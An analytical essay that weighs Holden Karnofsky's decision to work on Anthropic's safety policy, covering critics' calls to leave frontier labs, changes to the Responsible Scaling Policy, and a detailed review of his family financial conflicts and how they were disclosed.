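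### The case for leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked people in these jobs to reconsider. He granted that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He said each American company argues that it must win the race because only it would use the technology morally, and he rejected that argument.

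Bengio warned his readers about motivated reasoning because he had been guilty of it. For years he had told himself that the dangers were remote and that others would find solutions, which let him carry on with work he loved. The same risk applies to Karnofsky, whose marriage and career tie him to Anthropic. Those ties are a reason to check his argument against what the company has done, though they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

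Both men doubt that governments will regulate AI adequately in time. Karnofsky concludes that companies should do what they can meanwhile, while Bengio concludes that researchers should build safer systems elsewhere. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to develop AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it and that it needed people, so his letter was partly an appeal for recruits. The plan is unlikely to succeed on that budget. Anthropic alone has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

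People who leave can also monitor the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton announced that he was moving to METR and argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. METR has published evidence about Anthropic's models without having permanent staff there, which weakens one of Karnofsky's arguments. But METR depends on companies for access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

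In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, attacked what they took to be Anthropic's real plan. In CA23's account, Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. It would then push on to superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to secure the future. CA23 expected the lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research.

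A short lead is a serious problem for that plan, but it matters less to the case Karnofsky made to Wiblin, which requires Anthropic to stay near the front but not to have a long lead. CA23 also conceded that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, as Karnofsky had hoped.

### Whether rivals and regulators follow

The RSP is the best evidence that companies copy published policies and that lawmakers use them. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund write that the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

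It is less clear whether companies copy safeguards that lose them customers. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Williams and Freund also worry that companies will copy the weaker commitments in version 3.0 without adopting its reports and roadmap.

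Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies. By February 2026 he instead expected committed employees at some companies to do good work, and other companies to feel pressure to match the visible results. He wrote that RSPs get most of their effect from staff who take them seriously. On this view, it matters a great deal whether people like him stay.

Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who wrote the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduced, objected that a draft federal bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Williams and Freund thought that a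 company that says it cannot safely slow down alone should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

### Whether the company can hold itself back

Karnofsky's main example of the RSP changing Anthropic's behaviour is its defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy, and many departments had to cooperate to make them work. He believed Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the RSP, though he was unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. He was less positive about security. Staff disagreed over whether the ASL-3 standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access, and he worried that the focus on protecting models had led the company to neglect more routine precautions.

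Anthropic has also delayed a release. Amodei said that it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. He estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. If so, its leaders were willing to give up some commercial advantage for safety. But delaying a release does not necessarily slow research on the next model, and Amodei did not credit Karnofsky or the safety staff with the decision in his account.

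In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Calvin thought Anthropic's conduct contradicted this, citing its computing deals, in-house chip team and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, among other things. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for a slowdown. He defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

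Within nine months, Anthropic had to apply the new policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. On 10 November, five days after METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on its observations of current ones.

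Karnofsky read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to slow down or pause if it crossed this threshold without protection against state-backed attackers. Version 3.0 only requires the company to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise shortly before it would have had to keep it or invoke the escape clause. But Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about its models once honesty no longer forced it to stop, and Anthropic did declare the threshold met. The understated August report counts against his prediction, because the new policy had already removed the requirement to stop. The timing of the November statement suggests that METR's scrutiny may have helped prompt it, although Anthropic has not said so.

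## What was disclosed about conflicts of interest

Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's main safety policy while his wife held shares in the company that are now worth about $20 billion. Their marriage is publicly known, and critics mostly ask whether he and his employers disclosed enough about his ties, and whether anyone did anything about the conflicts beyond disclosing them.

### The 2017 grant page

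Open Philanthropy disclosed the earliest of these ties itself, near the end of its page on the OpenAI grant. It stated plainly that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy did not explain on the page how it had handled these ties, or say whether Karnofsky, who normally shared final approval of grants with Cari Tuna, had recused himself. The deal put him on OpenAI's board, so he could hardly have stayed out of it altogether, but someone else could have decided whether it was worth $30 million.

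At least two of Open Philanthropy's advisers also had a conflict, because they worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations best suited to a partnership, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it also consulted its advisers about the grant. It didn't specify whether the advisers who worked for OpenAI had taken part. It discussed the grant with other AI labs and safety organisations too, which gave it some protection against one-sided advice. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication, but they had no reason to object that the grant was too large.

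Open Philanthropy also saw some of this closeness as useful, expecting the "informal relationships" between its people and OpenAI's to help the two organisations communicate. This is reasonable, because a funder with no contacts in a small field would struggle to judge anyone in it. But people tend to overestimate this kind of benefit when the relationships are their own.

### Karnofsky's statements after Anthropic's founding

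Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI. An online critic pointed out that she and her brother both became vice-presidents there after Karnofsky joined the board. No public evidence shows that he was involved in either appointment. After she co-founded Anthropic in 2021, she and Karnofsky had a financial interest in two competing AI companies.

Karnofsky disclosed on his blog, Cold Takes, that his wife owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has described himself as having "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". He says he often mentioned the conflict on the blog when he wrote about related subjects.

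In 2023, when Karnofsky was taking leave to work on AI safety standards, the same critic asked how he would handle the conflict. The critic argued that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation that mainly looks helpful and keeps governments away, and that conflicts of interest usually work through bias and self-deception rather than a conscious plan. The critic also wrote that in 2017, under Karnofsky's leadership, Open Philanthropy decided to stop publishing relationship disclosures in most cases. If so, readers couldn't assume that a later grant involved no ties just because its page listed none.

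Karnofsky's answer was more specific than his earlier statements. His wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He planned to be "highly transparent" and regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew. For the moment he was only exploring options and giving advice. He thought he might have to limit himself to advising without formal powers, or might decide he could not work on safety standards at all.

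He did not give the number or value of the shares, describe any recusal from Open Philanthropy's decisions about AI companies, or respond to the point about its grant pages. Another forum critic asked how much of Anthropic his wife and brother-in-law owned, calling this highly material information that the public did not have. The question was fair, because readers who know only that a stake exists can't tell whether it is small or large.

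Within two years, Karnofsky had gone beyond giving advice and joined Anthropic's staff, where he worked on the policy that sets its safety commitments. This didn't break a promise, since he had only listed possibilities. But he had said he would discuss what the conflict meant for any formal role he took, and the fullest public discussion came in his interview with Wiblin, about six months after he started the job.

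### The unannounced hire

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman reported the hire in Fortune on 13 February, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Two people with direct knowledge told them what he was working on, and Anthropic confirmed it. The article noted that, with his hiring, three close family members held influential positions at the company.

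Forum users had to work out from public pages that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had said in April 2024 that he was leaving for the Carnegie Endowment, but according to Carnegie's website he was no longer there. Harvard listed him as an Anthropic employee, and LinkedIn gave the date of the move. One user was surprised that Karnofsky's own website still listed him at Carnegie. Another said Karnofsky had announced the move in several private Slack groups a few weeks earlier.

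People in Karnofsky's professional circle heard about his hiring before the public did. Companies rarely announce the hiring of a member of technical staff, and Karnofsky had listed the job on a public profile within weeks. But few such employees are married to the company's president, and even fewer also work on the rules meant to restrain the company. Anthropic could have issued a short statement disclosing the relationship, who decided to hire him, and who would review his work. Its reply to Fortune covered his title, duties and manager. He reported to Jared Kaplan rather than to his wife, which gives some separation, but Kaplan is also a co-founder and has a stake almost identical to hers.

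In his introduction to the July 2025 interview, Wiblin told his audience that Karnofsky's marriage gave him "a big financial stake" in Anthropic's success.

### Karnofsky's seats at Open Philanthropy

A separate concern is whether Karnofsky still helps govern Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the groups that study and criticise AI companies. Some online profiles still list him as a director, but they appear to be out of date.

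The organisation has two main legal entities with separate boards. A limited liability company employs the staff who recommend grants, and a nonprofit employs most of the researchers. When the company took over the grantmaking work in 2017, Karnofsky wrote in an Open Philanthropy announcement that he was one of its five managers. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, reproduces an older description of the nonprofit that includes him among its directors. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy no longer listed him on either board. In 2026, Coefficient Giving listed the company's managers as Tuna, Moskovitz, Elie Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger.

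Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants, has its own board. Its *Governance* page lists Tuna, Moskovitz and the investment adviser Divesh Makan. Karnofsky is not on that board, so he cannot vote on the grants. The public lists don't show exactly when he left the nonprofit's board, so he may have been both a director there and an Anthropic employee for a few months at most.

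Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* describes a much fuller process than the 2017 grant page does. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, including relatives, partners, close friends and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do. It may tell the other people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or require the investigator to withdraw. Failing to disclose a potential conflict can count against an employee's performance.

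The policy also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a funder's job. Karnofsky held such a seat at OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, another Open Philanthropy employee, later left Anthropic's board because his seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

Coefficient Giving publishes only a summary of its conflict-of-interest rules, and the summary doesn't mention Karnofsky or Anthropic. Outsiders can't check how the organisation applied the rules to him while he was co-chief executive or director of AI strategy, or whether the same rules existed then. He may have withdrawn from every decision that affected Anthropic, but no public document confirms it.

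### The funders' own Anthropic shares

Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund most of Coefficient Giving's work, also invested early in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), which reproduces a New York Times report of 19 November 2026, describes Moskovitz as a former board observer, who attended meetings without a vote. In early 2025 the couple transferred their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it.

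Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. It could be Good Ventures or another organisation, so there is no reliable public figure for Good Ventures' own holding. Whether Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares matters because a foundation that does has more to give away if the company prospers, even if nobody at the foundation gets richer. Good Ventures also funds groups that want Anthropic to slow down.

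So far the couple's public statements have not followed their financial interest. As the shares were about to start trading, Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

### Anthropic's share offering

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which brought it under much stricter disclosure rules. US securities regulations require companies to report related-party transactions, generally those over $120,000. These are deals between a company and its directors, senior executives, holders of more than 5% of its shares, or their immediate relatives, including spouses and siblings. A relative's job counts if the pay is high enough. The company must name the person, explain the relationship, give the amount, and describe how it reviews such deals.

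Karnofsky falls within the rule because Daniela Amodei is an executive and a director. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes her as president and chair of the board. She is also one of seven members of a company that controls 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports from the prospectus that Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares on 30 September, within a few percent of the stake of every other co-founder. The count includes about 264,500 stock options and restricted shares belonging to her spouse. Lichtenberg does not name the spouse or quote the prospectus on related-party transactions, so his report doesn't show what Anthropic disclosed about Karnofsky's pay.

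At the offer price of $83 a share, CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) put each co-founder's wealth at about $20 billion. The spouse's portion would be worth at most

264,500 × $83 ≈ $22 million,

and less after he paid to exercise the options. He may have other awards that the table leaves out because they vest later. Even so, the family's interest comes almost entirely from Daniela Amodei's shares, which are worth about 900 times as much. If she keeps the pledge that Karnofsky described in 2023 and gives away 80% of them, she would still have about $4 billion.

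The figures show how much of Anthropic the family owns, which the forum critic had asked, but they came out after Karnofsky had finished the work in which the conflict mattered most. Version 3.0 of the RSP, for which he accepted significant responsibility, came out eight months before the prospectus. Anthropic was a private company then and had no duty to publish its shareholders' stakes. Karnofsky could probably have given a rough figure, though confidentiality rules may have stopped him.

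Giving money away doesn't remove the conflict either, because a donor who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Karnofsky among the company's many links to effective altruism and describes the full set of connections as hard to map.

### Whether disclosure was enough

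Karnofsky's defenders can argue that disclosure worked as intended. The 2017 page mentioned the house, the advisers and the engagement, and critics have used those facts ever since. Readers of Cold Takes could take his interest in Anthropic into account in judging what he wrote about AI companies. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that many people advising on safety standards work directly for AI companies and have a more direct conflict than he did at the time. He did not think this could be a reason to exclude them from the discussion.

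This defence works well for his essays, where readers can check his reasoning and reject it, but less well for decisions made in private. Someone who learns that a funder's chief executive is engaged to the sister of a researcher at the grantee still can't see which alternatives he considered or how hard he negotiated. The public also can't see which drafts of a safety policy Anthropic rejected. In these cases disclosure gives people a reason to be suspicious but no way to find out whether they are right.

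GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* page discloses more, describing both a conflict of interest and what GiveWell did about it. Daniela Amodei sits on the boards of both GiveWell and Anthropic. The heads of two charities that GiveWell deals with serve on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. GiveWell lists these connections and states that Amodei recuses herself from its board's decisions about the two people and their organisations.

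Recusal suits a board that votes on one charity at a time, but it would not have worked for Karnofsky at Anthropic, because almost everything in his job affects the company's value. A commenter on Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic argued that people who assess whether a model is safe should first make sure they would not lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. Anthropic accepts a version of this principle in its governance, since the prospectus describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested". It did not apply the principle to Karnofsky, who was leading work on the RSP, and could not have done so while he was married to a co-founder. The practical alternative was independent review of his work, but version 3.0 of the RSP requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

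The public evidence doesn't support the charge that Karnofsky concealed his main ties. He or his employer disclosed the engagement, the marriage and the existence of the shares, in most cases years before they became news. The unannounced hire and the missing share figures are real but smaller gaps. The evidence much better supports the complaint that nobody showed how they managed the conflicts. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic has published a recusal or an independent review covering his position. Private safeguards may have existed, but the public would have to take them on trust.

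Nobody has shown that a family tie changed a decision. The strongest candidate is the removal of Anthropic's commitment to pause, because a long pause could have cost Karnofsky's family billions of dollars. He had proposed his escape clause in 2024, before he joined the staff, so he held the view before his own job depended on the company. But he was already married to Anthropic's president, so the earlier date doesn't rule out bias. Williams and Freund, who were outside the company, also came to accept the revision.
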